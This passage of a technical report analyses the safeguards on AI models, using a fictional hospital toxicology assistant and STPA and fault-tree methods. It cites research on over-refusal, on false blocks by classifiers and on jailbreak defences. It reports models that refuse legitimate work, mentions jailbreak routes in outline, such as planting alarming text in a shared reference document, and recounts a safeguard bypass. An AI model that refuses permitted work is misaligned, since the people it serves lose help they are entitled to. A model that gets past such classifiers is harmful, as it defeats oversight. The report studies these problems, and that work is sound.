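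3. They agree on requirements and on the measures that will meet them.
4. Once a system design exists, they repeat the comparison in more detail and decide where each measure will go.
5. They compare the requirements that fall on the same piece of hardware or software.
6. They review the detailed design together.
7. They agree on requirements for production, operation, maintenance and disposal.

At the third and fourth points, each team records how its own measures serve its own requirements, and then the teams exchange lists. The safety team judges the security measures against the safety requirements, and the security team does the reverse. They mark O where a measure helps to meet a requirement, C where the requirement depends on the measure, and X where the measure may violate the requirement. Then they meet to discuss the results and look for alternatives to the measures marked X.

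The exchange lets the people who understand the side effects make the judgement. An AI provider's security staff may know exactly what a classifier blocks but not how a blocked answer affects a clinician. The comparison can also save work. In an example from Nigam and colleagues, a message authentication code already detects accidental corruption, so a separate checksum is unnecessary.

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues tried the method on a convoy of vehicles that drive close together and exchange messages by radio. They found a familiar conflict between encryption and fast message delivery, and another between installing security updates and keeping the vehicles running. For the second, they suggest two memory banks, so the vehicle can install an update in one while it runs from the other. They offer the case as an illustration and call for further validation. The method uses 26 matrices, so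 a small team would probably want to start with those that compare measures with requirements.

### A worked example: the hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant for its toxicologists. A software supplier builds it on a model that an AI provider hosts. The example and all its figures are fictional.

The analysts begin with losses. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, found that AI systems need a broad list. For a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, they included the babies' lives, the staff's time, the physician's reputation and the patients' privacy. The toxicology analysts choose three losses: a patient comes to harm (L1), someone uses the assistant to poison a person (L2), and confidential patient details leak (L3). They then identify four hazards:

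- **H1:** A clinician treating a poisoned patient has no usable answer in time (L1).
- **H2:** A clinician relies on an answer without knowing that it is wrong or incomplete (L1).
- **H3:** Someone planning a poisoning has usable instructions (L2).
- **H4:** Patient details have reached someone who does not need them (L3).

The next step is to map the control structure. A request goes from the clinician through the application to the provider's classifier, which passes it to the main model or blocks it. If the classifier blocks it, the application can send it to the fallback model. The classifier also checks answers on their way back.

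| Part of the system | What it can do | What information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Set the classifier's threshold, replace models, suspend accounts | Logs, reports of abuse, complaints from customers |
| Classifier | Pass or block a request or an answer | The text of the request and the answer |
| Main model and fallback model | Answer or refuse | The text that reaches them |
| Application | Send requests, call the fallback, choose what the clinician sees | Answers and status codes |
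| Clinician | Ask, rephrase, treat the patient | The screen and the patient's condition |

The table already shows some problems. The classifier receives only text, and a clinician whose request is wrongly blocked has no direct way to tell the provider. Rismani and colleagues found that missing feedback between teams was a common cause of loss in their own cases.

The analysts should also ask who can reverse each command. Carlucci and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of AI developers and found a named role that could expand the use of a model but none that could restrict it. The hospital may find the opposite problem, since someone at the provider can tighten the classifier after an attack but perhaps nobody has the job of loosening it.

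The third step applies the standard questions to the control action "block".

| Question | Unsafe case | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The classifier passes a poisoner's request | H3 |
| Given when harmful | The classifier blocks a toxicologist's question about a lethal dose | H1 |
| Given too early | The classifier reacts to a toxin's name in a case report before it has processed the question, which is about treatment | H1 |
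| Given too late | The classifier stops an answer after the dose and before the warning | H2, H3 |
| Applied too long | After one false block, the rest of the conversation goes to the weaker fallback model | H2 |
| Stopped too soon | The poisoner opens a new conversation and asks again | H3 |

A safeguard that cuts off a response after the dose but before the warning fails to stop a poisoner and also withholds safety information from a clinician. A team that counted only blocked requests would miss this.

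### From causes to requirements

In the fourth step, the analysts look for causes. Several ordinary faults could make the classifier block the toxicologist. Its training examples may include few questions from clinicians. The application may attach an old case report full of toxin names, or the provider may have changed the threshold since the hospital tested the system.

An attacker could cause the same block deliberately by planting alarming text in a reference document that the application attaches to every request. Attackers could also cause blocks without targeting the hospital. If someone publishes a jailbreak that imitates medical language, the provider may tighten the classifier in a hurry and block more doctors.

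Clinicians may also cause trouble. Staff who are tired of false blocks may find wording that gets past the classifier and pin it to the office wall. They mean no harm but have written a jailbreak that any visitor can copy. Like the driver who hacks a leased battery, they defeat a safeguard for their own convenience, and separate safety and security teams might both leave them out of their analyses.

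The analysts turn these causes into requirements:

- **R1:** The clinician gets a usable answer, or a clear notice that there is none, within 30 seconds.
- **R2:** The system does not give poisoning instructions to someone who merely claims to be a clinician.
- **R3:** The application shows an answer only after the classifier has checked all of it.
- **R4:** If the classifier blocks a genuine clinical question, the fallback model answers it.
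- **R5:** The provider suspends an account as soon as it detects abuse.
- **R6:** Abuse by one person does not cut off other clinicians.
- **R7:** The provider receives enough context to recognise a clinical request.
- **R8:** Patient details stay inside the hospital.

They then compare the requirements in pairs, as in TOMSAC, and mark an X where two may clash.

| Pair | Mark | Reason and possible remedy |
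|---|---|---|
| R1 and R3 | X | Holding back an answer takes time. An answer that takes 12 seconds to write and 5 to check meets both requirements, but a very long answer may not. |
| R2 and R4 | X | A fallback that answers the toxicologist also answers a poisoner who uses the same words. |
| R5 and R6 | X | If the hospital has one shared account, suspending it cuts off everyone. Separate logins remove the clash. |
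| R7 and R8 | X | A full case history would show that the request is clinical but reveal the patient. The application could send the user's role and leave out the patient's details. |

Some requirements help with both kinds of hazard. R3, for example, keeps a clinician from acting on a partial answer and a poisoner from reading the dangerous part, so it gets an O on both sides. Most of the conflicts have a workable remedy, but R2 and R4 will conflict as long as the system has only the text of the request. To resolve that conflict, the hospital would need other evidence about who is asking, such as a verified identity.

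### How often the clinician gets no answer

STPA has shown how the clinician could end up without an answer, and analysts can use a fault tree to estimate how often this would happen. The top event, "no usable answer", occurs when the main route and the fallback both fail. The main route fails if the classifier wrongly blocks the request or the main model is down.

Suppose that the classifier wrongly blocks 2 per cent of requests, the main model is down for 0.1 per cent, and the fallback fails on 10 per cent of the requests it receives. The main route then fails on 1 − (0.98 × 0.999), or about 2.1 per cent, of requests. The fallback fails on a tenth of these, so about 0.21 per cent of all requests, or 21 in every 10,000, fail on both routes.

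The tree has two minimal cut sets: a false block with a fallback failure, and an outage with a fallback failure. Both include a fallback failure, so halving the fallback's failure rate would halve the total failure rate. Eliminating outages would prevent only one failure per 10,000 requests.

This estimate assumes that the fallback is no more likely to fail on a blocked request than on any other. That is doubtful, because the same alarming words may trigger both the classifier and the fallback model's trained refusal. If this makes the fallback fail on 60 per cent of blocked requests, the clinician gets no usable answer in about 1.3 per cent of all requests, six times the estimate.

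Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables both a part and its backup. For example, a power cut may stop both the main and fallback models if they run in the same data centre.

| Assumption about the fallback | No usable answer | Requests per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It fails on 10% of everything it receives | 0.2% | 21 |
| It fails on 10% of blocked requests and always goes down with the main model | 0.3% | 30 |
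| It fails on 60% of everything it receives | 1.3% | 126 |
| It fails whenever the main route fails | 2.1% | 210 |

The calculation also assumes that false blocks and outages are independent, but outages are so rare that even a complete overlap would change the first result by only one request in 10,000. The hospital should concentrate on testing the fallback with requests that the classifier has blocked, because a test on ordinary questions would measure the 10 per cent rate and not the 60 per cent rate that applies to blocked requests.

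Khlaaf objects to using fault trees and FMEA for AI because engineers developed them for hardware that fails at random, whereas software failures are systematic and follow from the design. The objection applies to the assumption that repeated requests are blocked independently. A classifier that scores the same text the same way will block it again. If blocks were random and independent, a clinician who asked twice would be blocked both times in only 0.04 per cent of cases.

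The 2 per cent false-block rate can still be useful if the hospital treats it as a share of the questions its staff ask, but the hospital then needs to know which questions are wrongly blocked. Suppose a tenth of all requests concern lethal doses and account for 18 of every 20 false blocks. The false-block rate for those requests is then 18 per cent. If the fallback fails 60 per cent of the time, clinicians get no answer to about 11 per cent of their questions about lethal doses, which may well be the most urgent questions they ask.

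Common causes can also develop gradually. Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent inside a fictional AI company and noticed that one set of policies shaped the agent, its monitoring and the human review of its code. If staff under pressure to work faster gradually relaxed those policies, all the controls would weaken together. A provider under pressure from jailbreaks could instead make the classifier, the main model and the fallback all more likely to refuse. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that a common cause can appear suddenly, when a new model arrives while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.

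The standard defence is to use a backup that differs from the original. The hospital might choose a fallback from another provider or keep a poisons reference on its own computers. Adding a provider also gives attackers another supplier to exploit, so the team should put this remedy through the same comparison as the others.

### Estimating what attackers will do

A false-block rate is measured on past requests, but an attacker can change it overnight. If someone plants alarming text in the shared reference document, the rate for requests that include it may rise from 2 per cent to 100. Nigam and colleagues argue that detailed calculations based on the probability of faults no longer make sense once attacks are considered. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of tree methods, calls probabilities in security fault trees debatable and reports advice to use the tree to show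 how the system fails. Carlucci and colleagues gave no likelihoods for their hazards because estimates from public documents would seem more precise than they are.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method doesn't require guessing how likely an attack is. It assigns probabilities to accidental failures and specifies how much money, time or other resources each attack step requires. It then finds the best result an attacker could achieve with each amount of resources.

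In the hospital example, suppose that planting the text takes ten hours of work and overloading the fallback takes forty. With the better fallback, which fails 10 per cent of the time, an attacker has these choices:

| Attack | Cost | Affected requests with no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0.2% |
| Plant the text | 10 hours | 10% |
| Overload the fallback | 40 hours | 2.1% |
| Do both | 50 hours | 100% |

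An attacker has no reason to overload the fallback alone, because doing so takes longer than planting the text and achieves less. The other three choices form the Pareto front, the set of options that an attacker cannot improve on without spending more time. If the fallback shares the classifier's blind spot, the same ten hours spent planting the text leave 60 per cent of the affected requests unanswered. The hospital can therefore see the value of a more independent fallback without deciding how many attackers to expect.

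The cost of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg describes a system that goes down if either of its two components stops working. A component stops working only if it suffers a failure, which has a 50 per cent chance, and is also attacked, which costs 10. An attacker who must act before seeing any failures has to spend 20 to reach a 75 per cent chance of success. One who can see the failures first has the same chance but spends at most 10, and 7.5 on average. A public page showing clinicians when the fallback is down could give an attacker the same advantage.

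The attack times are still estimates, and a published jailbreak can reduce ten hours to ten minutes. But the hospital can check them by hiring testers and timing their work, whereas it has no comparable test for how many people will decide to attack. It should repeat the calculation whenever a new technique makes one of the steps faster.

### Published uses on language models and other AI systems

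The published work on AI consists mostly of demonstrations. Rismani and colleagues come closest to the hospital's problem. Besides the sepsis warning system and an automatic insulin pump, they analysed image generators whose filters screen both the user's prompt and the finished picture. They treat a filter as badly designed if its threshold lets through too many harmful images or blocks too much legitimate use. The unsafe action may therefore be a developer's choice of threshold, made long before anyone uses the system. They also found that retraining or wider use can change what a system does faster than its safeguards change, a cause that ordinary STPA does not usually consider.

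Several analyses have examined language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Mylius used STPA to look for ways an agent inside an AI company could leak sensitive code. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards and then enforcing strict rules about which data may flow where. Such rules could prevent some unsafe actions entirely, whereas a classifier only makes them less likely. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use a language model to help with hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include a tool emailing a report while errors remain unresolved and a false system description steering the analysis.

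In their study of the coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues examined a case in which the order to shut down an agent comes only after it has done damage. Staff may have recognised the danger but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue. The delay could happen even if every person and program worked as intended. The researchers had only public documents and did not confirm that any of the hazards they identified occur in practice. They also used language models to suggest possible causes, and caution that this can skew which causes analysts consider.

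Outsiders can't check such findings without figures that only the developers hold, such as how long staff take to act on an alert. Publishing those figures in full could help attackers find gaps in the monitoring, so Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers publish summaries and give the complete data to an auditor in confidence.

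## How to measure what a safeguard costs legitimate users

The hospital's analysts assumed that the classifier wrongly blocks 2 per cent of requests. To measure the rate, they would have to choose which requests to test, and that choice can change the result a lot. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested one set of Anthropic classifiers on both ordinary conversations and difficult chemistry questions. The classifiers caused extra refusals in 0.38 per cent of the conversations and wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the chemistry questions.

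### What to record

A team should record four quantities for every safeguard, each time comparing the system with and without it.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests let through | Harmful test requests that get a usable answer, divided by all harmful test requests | Testing plain requests but no jailbreaks |
| False blocks | Number of false blocks, divided by all legitimate requests | Counting the blocks of only one layer |
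| Accuracy lost | Share of ordinary tasks done correctly without the safeguard, minus the share with it | Leaving refused tasks out of the total |
| Delay and computing cost | Time and computing per request with the safeguard, divided by the same figures without it | Forgetting retries and fallback answers |

Leaving refused tasks out of accuracy figures can make a system look much better than it is. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked language models to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of the toxin sequences and 37 of the harmless ones, so its accuracy figures cover only the other 106. Suppose 100 clinicians each asked a hospital assistant a harmless question, and it refused 37 and answered 60 of the other 63 correctly. It would be right in 95 per cent of its answers, but only 60 of the 100 clinicians would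 have a correct answer.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on biosecurity tasks, also leaves refused runs out of its pass rate. But it reports the model's refusals and the provider's blocks separately, each as a share of all attempts, so readers can see how many runs the pass rate excludes.

A single refusal rate is not enough to compare models, because it mixes justified refusals with false blocks. *RefusalBench* (2026) scores models with Youden's J, the share of dual-use biology prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign ones it refuses. A model that refuses 60 per cent of the dual-use prompts and 10 per cent of the benign ones scores 0.5, while one that refuses 70 and 40 per cent scores 0.3. But the score counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, so blocking a toxicologist's legitimate question about a lethal dose could improve it.

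Users may be charged for false blocks as well as losing time to them. According to Anthropic's help page, the company charges for a request to Opus 5.5 that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears. The company says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does not charge if the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request that early. If another model then answers, Anthropic charges for that answer separately.

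### Test sets of harmless requests

Researchers find false blocks quickly by testing with harmless requests that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and another puts a violent word in a safe setting, such as a video game. The set also includes 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones by only a few words, so a model cannot do well by answering everything.

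Röttger and colleagues read every reply and marked it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Partial refusals include replies that decline and then answer anyway. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6 per cent. Without the model's original system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation), full refusals fell to 14 per cent and partial refusals to 15.6 per cent. The researchers concluded that models were reacting to particular words.

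*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. A language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as five prompts meant to be harmless, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The resulting 80,000 prompts include a hard subset of about 1,000, each of which at least three leading models had refused. A separate set of 600 toxic prompts is used to identify models that answer everything.

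The voting models passed as safe 16 per cent of the prompts that experts had labelled harmful. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful, about 1.8 per cent of the final set would be harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, because models are more likely to refuse prompts that really are harmful. A careful model should therefore refuse a few of the prompts labelled safe.

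Refusal rates on such test sets are much higher than in real traffic because the researchers chose borderline requests. Cui and colleagues note that a random sample of natural prompts produces very few refusals. Suppose one real request in 500 resembles the test prompts, and a system refuses 20 per cent of those requests and no others. Its false-block rate is 20 per cent on the test set and 0.04 per cent in traffic. The test set is good for comparing two versions of a safeguard, but not for estimating how many users either version blocks.

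Test sets also go out of date, and a good score on the older XSTest set is now poor evidence that a model rarely blocks legitimate users. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six deployed models in August 2026 on prompts from ten public sets. The models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent of the XSTest prompts, but between 15.2 and 45.2 per cent of those in FalseReject, a newer set. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a weak negative correlation between models' results on XSTest and on a newer test of false blocks.

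Jordan also recorded which layer stopped each request. The provider's classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4 per cent of OR-Bench's hard prompts, and the model itself refused 6.2 per cent. Counting only the model's refusals would have missed most of the unanswered requests.

A low false-block rate may mean that a safeguard is weak. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found that those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. *SSP-Bench* found a correlation of 0.84 on its own tests. A false-block rate therefore means little unless the team also reports how many harmful requests got through.

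### Eleven defences on six small models

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured all four quantities for eleven published jailbreak defences. They added each defence to small open models from the DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families.

PPL rejects text that a language model rates as improbable, since some jailbreaks contain strings of gibberish. LlamaGuard uses a separate model to check the answer, and Self-Exam prompts the model to check its own. Six other defences work on the request. Self-Defend has the model look for harm before answering, Intention Analysis has it work out what the user wants, and Self-Paraphrase has it reword the request. PriorityGoal instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness, Self-Reminder instructs it to act responsibly, and In-Context Defense shows it examples of safe replies. SmoothLLM runs several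 altered copies of the request, and Retokenization splits its words into unusual pieces, both to disrupt the wording that a jailbreak depends on.

The table gives the results for Mistral. The refusal columns count only full refusals. The maths questions come from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and the health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam.

| Defence | Unsafe prompts accepted | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Ordinary queries refused | Maths correct | Health correct | Response time |
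|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 55% | 42% | 1.0× |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1% | 10% | 1.1× |
| PriorityGoal | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 48% | 16% | 0.8× |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 1% | 24% | 0.8× |
| LlamaGuard | 25.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 55% | 14% | 1.0× |
| Retokenization | 25.5% | 12.9% | 29.0% | 32% | 13% | 0.7× |
| Self-Exam | 25.6% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 55% | 42% | 1.1× |
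| PPL | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 55% | 42% | 1.1× |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 44% | 41% | 6.1× |
| Self-Reminder | 27.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 54% | 37% | 0.8× |
| Self-Paraphrase | 31.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 32% | 8% | 1.5× |
| In-Context Defense | 35.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 54% | 43% | 0.7× |

Self-Defend stopped nearly all the unsafe prompts, but it also refused two-thirds of ordinary queries and left the model almost unable to do school maths. On Gemma, the same defence cut the share of unsafe prompts accepted from 11.1 per cent to zero, but it fully refused 53.2 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts. Under Self-Defend, Llama refused only 4.4 per cent of ordinary queries and kept its maths score of 81 per cent, but its health score fell from 53 to 14 per cent.

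The PriorityGoal safeguard looks like a reasonable compromise on Mistral, at least for users who don't ask about health. But on Llama it raised the share of unsafe prompts the model accepted from 7.5 to 25.6 per cent and cut the maths score from 81 to 8 per cent. A team that changes its model therefore has to measure the safeguard again.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the subject. LlamaGuard did not change Mistral's maths score but cut its health score by two-thirds, and it reduced Llama's law score from 31 to 9 per cent. These scores do not distinguish wrong answers from refusals. A clinician would want to know the difference, because a refusal is easier to notice than a wrong answer.

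SmoothLLM was by far the slowest defence because it generates several answers for each request. On both Mistral and Llama, it took about six times as long and used about six times as much energy. LlamaGuard made Llama process nearly twelve times as much text per request but hardly changed the time or energy. A customer who pays by the amount of text would still pay more. The five defences that seem to speed up Mistral mostly shortened its answers.

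Zhang, Chen and colleagues recommend rule-based filters such as PPL for general-purpose assistants because they preserve accuracy and add little delay. Their own results are evidence against this, because PPL fully refused between 42.9 and 44.9 per cent of ordinary queries on all six models and barely reduced acceptance of unsafe prompts. The filter may reject the short or oddly worded messages that people type but pass carefully written exam questions. Measuring only accuracy and speed would make it appear to have almost no effect on legitimate users.

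Some errors in the paper affect how to read its results. It describes XSTest as having 250 unsafe and 200 safe prompts, the reverse of the original. The published rates fit the original counts. 80.8 per cent is exactly 202 of 250 safe prompts, and 0.5 per cent, the lowest non-zero acceptance rate, is one of 200 unsafe prompts. The rates for ordinary queries move in steps of about 0.4 points, which suggests roughly 250 queries, not the 1,000 the paper mentions. In a few rows the full and partial refusals add up to more than 100 per cent, so the full refusal rates are more reliable for comparison.

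The acceptance rates are also weak evidence about jailbreaks, because XSTest's unsafe prompts are plain questions. SmoothLLM is designed for altered prompts, which plain questions don't resemble, so the study may underrate it. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only small models in English, and that the balance may differ in larger commercial systems. Most of the defences are instructions or simple checks added to a finished model, whereas a company like Anthropic trains dedicated classifiers and adjusts them on real traffic.

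### Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic

The prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers, but it would have refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version to block information about chemical weapons, using many more examples of harmless content and resetting its thresholds. It blocked over 95 per cent of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The human testers had attacked the prototype, so their results do not apply directly to the improved version, which uses less compute and is more permissive.

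The 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant, but that mainly reflects the small sample and does not show that the true increase was zero.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are affected most. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry queries from real users, the classifiers blocked 3.4 per cent in addition to the 3.6 per cent the model already refused. That increase is about nine times the one in general traffic. The classifiers wrongly flagged only 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam, but 26 per cent of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not capable enough at chemistry. Experts such as the toxicologist are likely to ask the kind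 of question that the classifiers wrongly flag.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which checks traffic in two stages. A linear probe screens every exchange while the model is writing and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Because a suspicious score from the probe only triggers the second check, the probe can be sensitive without blocking many people.

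The researchers ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which records what a safeguard would have blocked without blocking it. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. They compare this with the earlier 0.38 per cent, but that figure is an increase in refusals per conversation, measured on different traffic. Their own table has a fairer comparison, with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design in the first row.

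| System | Computing overhead, relative to the 2025 design | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attack attempts | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A linear probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

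The clearest improvement is in the added computing cost, which Anthropic puts at about 1 per cent of the cost of running the model. The final system flags about a third fewer queries than the 2025 design, but more than the two designs in between. The probe was more likely than the other classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests, so scientists may have gained less than other users.

The evidence that the new design protects better is weaker. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 1 in 198,000 attempts on the new design. At the old rate, they would have expected to find between three and four on the new design, and would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

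The 0.05 per cent includes any harmful queries the classifiers flagged, so wrongly flagged queries make up at most that share of traffic. It also excludes the model's own refusals and covers only the classifiers, which target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider can choose a much higher rate, as Anthropic did with the safety margin around biology when it launched Claude Fable 5.

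A hospital would struggle to check a rate this low. If it tests *n* legitimate requests and none are blocked, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of false blocks is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate below 0.05 per cent would take 6,000 requests with no blocks, or two months of testing at 100 requests a day. The hospital could reasonably start with 300 real toxicology questions. If none were blocked, it could rule out a rate above about 1 per cent among the users most at risk of being blocked.

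Conversation logs can also show what people do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared how often users sent another message after a model refused a prompt and after it answered a nearly identical one. This separates the effect of the refusal from the effect of the topic. Of 13 sets of conversations with enough data, seven showed a clear drop in follow-up messages after refusals, ranging from 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The logs come from older models, including the original GPT-4, so the size of the effect may have changed.

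Users can continue a conversation without getting help. Kireyev attributes one apparent increase in engagement after refusals to users who kept retrying the same request. A toxicologist who rephrases a question four times would count as engaged, so a hospital should record whether the user eventually got an answer and how long it took.

### From requests to tasks

A false-block rate of 0.05 per cent per request matters more for an AI agent than for someone who asks a single question, because the agent may send the model hundreds of requests during one task. Each time it opens a file or runs a command, it sends the result back to the model. If each request has a chance *p* of a false block and the blocks are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 200 requests, this is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

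| False-block rate per request | 1 request | 20 requests | 200 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |

A team can also start with a target for task completion and calculate the false-block rate needed to meet it. For 99 per cent of 200-request tasks to finish without a false block, the safeguard could wrongly block only about 0.005 per cent of requests, or one in 20,000.

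False blocks are rarely independent, because they tend to cluster around certain subjects, as in the hospital example. Suppose that the average rate is still 0.05 per cent but every false block falls on the 1 per cent of tasks that involve toxicology. The rate within those tasks is then 5 per cent per request, and almost every task that runs to 200 requests is blocked at least once. Only 1 per cent of all tasks are affected, compared with 9.5 per cent under independence, but toxicologists can hardly finish any of their tasks. A provider that looked only at the overall share of interrupted tasks would think the clustered case much better.

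Blocks can also cluster within a task. Anthropic warns that if a user switches back to the original model after a fallback, the same safeguard may fire again while the flagged request remains in the conversation. Editing the message often helps a person, but an agent that resends the same history is likely to trigger the safeguard again. A team that counts each retry as a false block could therefore count one problem many times. The team should record the number of tasks interrupted and the time lost as well as the number of blocks.

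Every file and search result an agent reads also gives the classifiers another chance to block legitimate work by mistake. Suppose the agent reads five new documents with each request, and each document has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a false block. Over 200 requests it reads 1,000 documents. If the blocks are independent, the chance of at least one interruption rises from 9.5 to about 18 per cent. A short test question with no attachments would miss this risk, so the hospital should test complete tasks with the case reports and reference documents its staff use.

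## How to decide how much to block

After measuring a safeguard's downsides, a team can use a simple rule from decision theory to set the blocking threshold. The rule uses three quantities: the probability that a request is harmful, how bad it is to block a legitimate request, and how bad it is to answer a harmful one.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, C_block the cost of a false block and C_miss the cost of a miss, which is a harmful request that gets an answer. Blocking does damage only if the request was legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Answering does damage only if the request was harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

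p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block,

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

Suppose a false block does 1 unit of harm, perhaps by making a student spend a few minutes looking something up elsewhere, and a miss does 100,000. The threshold for blocking is then 1/100,001, or about 0.001 per cent, so the classifier should block a question even if only two in every 100,000 people who ask it mean harm. In an emergency, a false block might do 1,000 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 1,000/101,000, or about 1 per cent.

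The toxicologist's question about a lethal dose could fall between the two thresholds. If one in 1,000 people who ask it is planning a poisoning, p is 0.1 per cent, so a general chat service should block the question and an emergency department's assistant should answer it. Because the classifier receives only the text, it cannot apply both thresholds unless the provider sets a separate one for the hospital's account.

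A classifier's score is usually not the p in the rule. Suppose a team trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A score of 0.99 then means the odds are 99 to 1 that an example from that mixture is harmful. If only one real request in 100,000 is harmful, the odds for a real request with the same score fall to 99 to 99,999, a chance of about 0.1 per cent. A true chance of 0.001 per cent corresponds to a score of about 0.5, so a team that wanted to block at that chance and set its score threshold to 0.00001 would block almost everything.

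A fallback to a weaker model lowers C_block, since the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic made this argument when it launched Claude Fable 5, whose blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Less harm from false blocks justifies more blocking, but only for users whose questions the weaker model can handle.

### What counts as the cost of a miss

C_miss should include only the harm that the answer adds to what other tools already allow. If a poisoner can find the same dose in a library's pharmacology textbook, refusing to give it prevents very little harm.

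One way to estimate C_miss, the added harm from answering an attacker, is H × (q₁ − q₀), where H is the harm a successful attack would do, q₁ is the attacker's chance of success with the answer, and q₀ is the chance without it. If H is 10 million and the answer raises the chance from 2 to 3 per cent, C_miss is 100,000. If a false block does 1 unit of harm, blocking is then justified when the probability of misuse is above about 0.001 per cent. If the attacker could already reach a 2.9 per cent chance with another tool, C_miss is only 10,000 and the threshold rises to about 0.01 per cent.

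Anthropic uses the same principle in a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would be rated zero today because every security scanner detects it.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code to demonstrate an attack, which every model Anthropic tested could do too. The bypass therefore provided almost nothing that other models couldn't, but Anthropic still patched the classifier against the technique.

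Developers have an interest in finding that their models add little to what attackers can already do, so an outside tester should repeat such comparisons. The results also go out of date as the tools available to attackers improve. If several companies each answer a question because the others' models would, attackers can get the answer from any of them, even though each company might have refused had it been the only one.

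Causing serious harm usually takes more than one answer from a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes tests of whether the model could help someone through the many steps required to make a chemical or biological weapon. Failing to block one request may therefore contribute only a small share of the harm, and monitoring may catch the project later. But a jailbreak that works on the first step may well work on the rest, so a team should not treat each step as an independent chance to stop the attacker.

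### Base rates

When harmful requests are rare, nearly all the requests a classifier blocks are legitimate. If 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of legitimate ones will block 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. Only about one blocked request in 530 is harmful. A provider that closed accounts after a single block would close hundreds of innocent users' accounts for each attacker's.

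Catching more harmful requests would hardly change that ratio, because only five are left to catch. Cutting the false-block rate to 0.05 per cent would bring the ratio to about one in 54.

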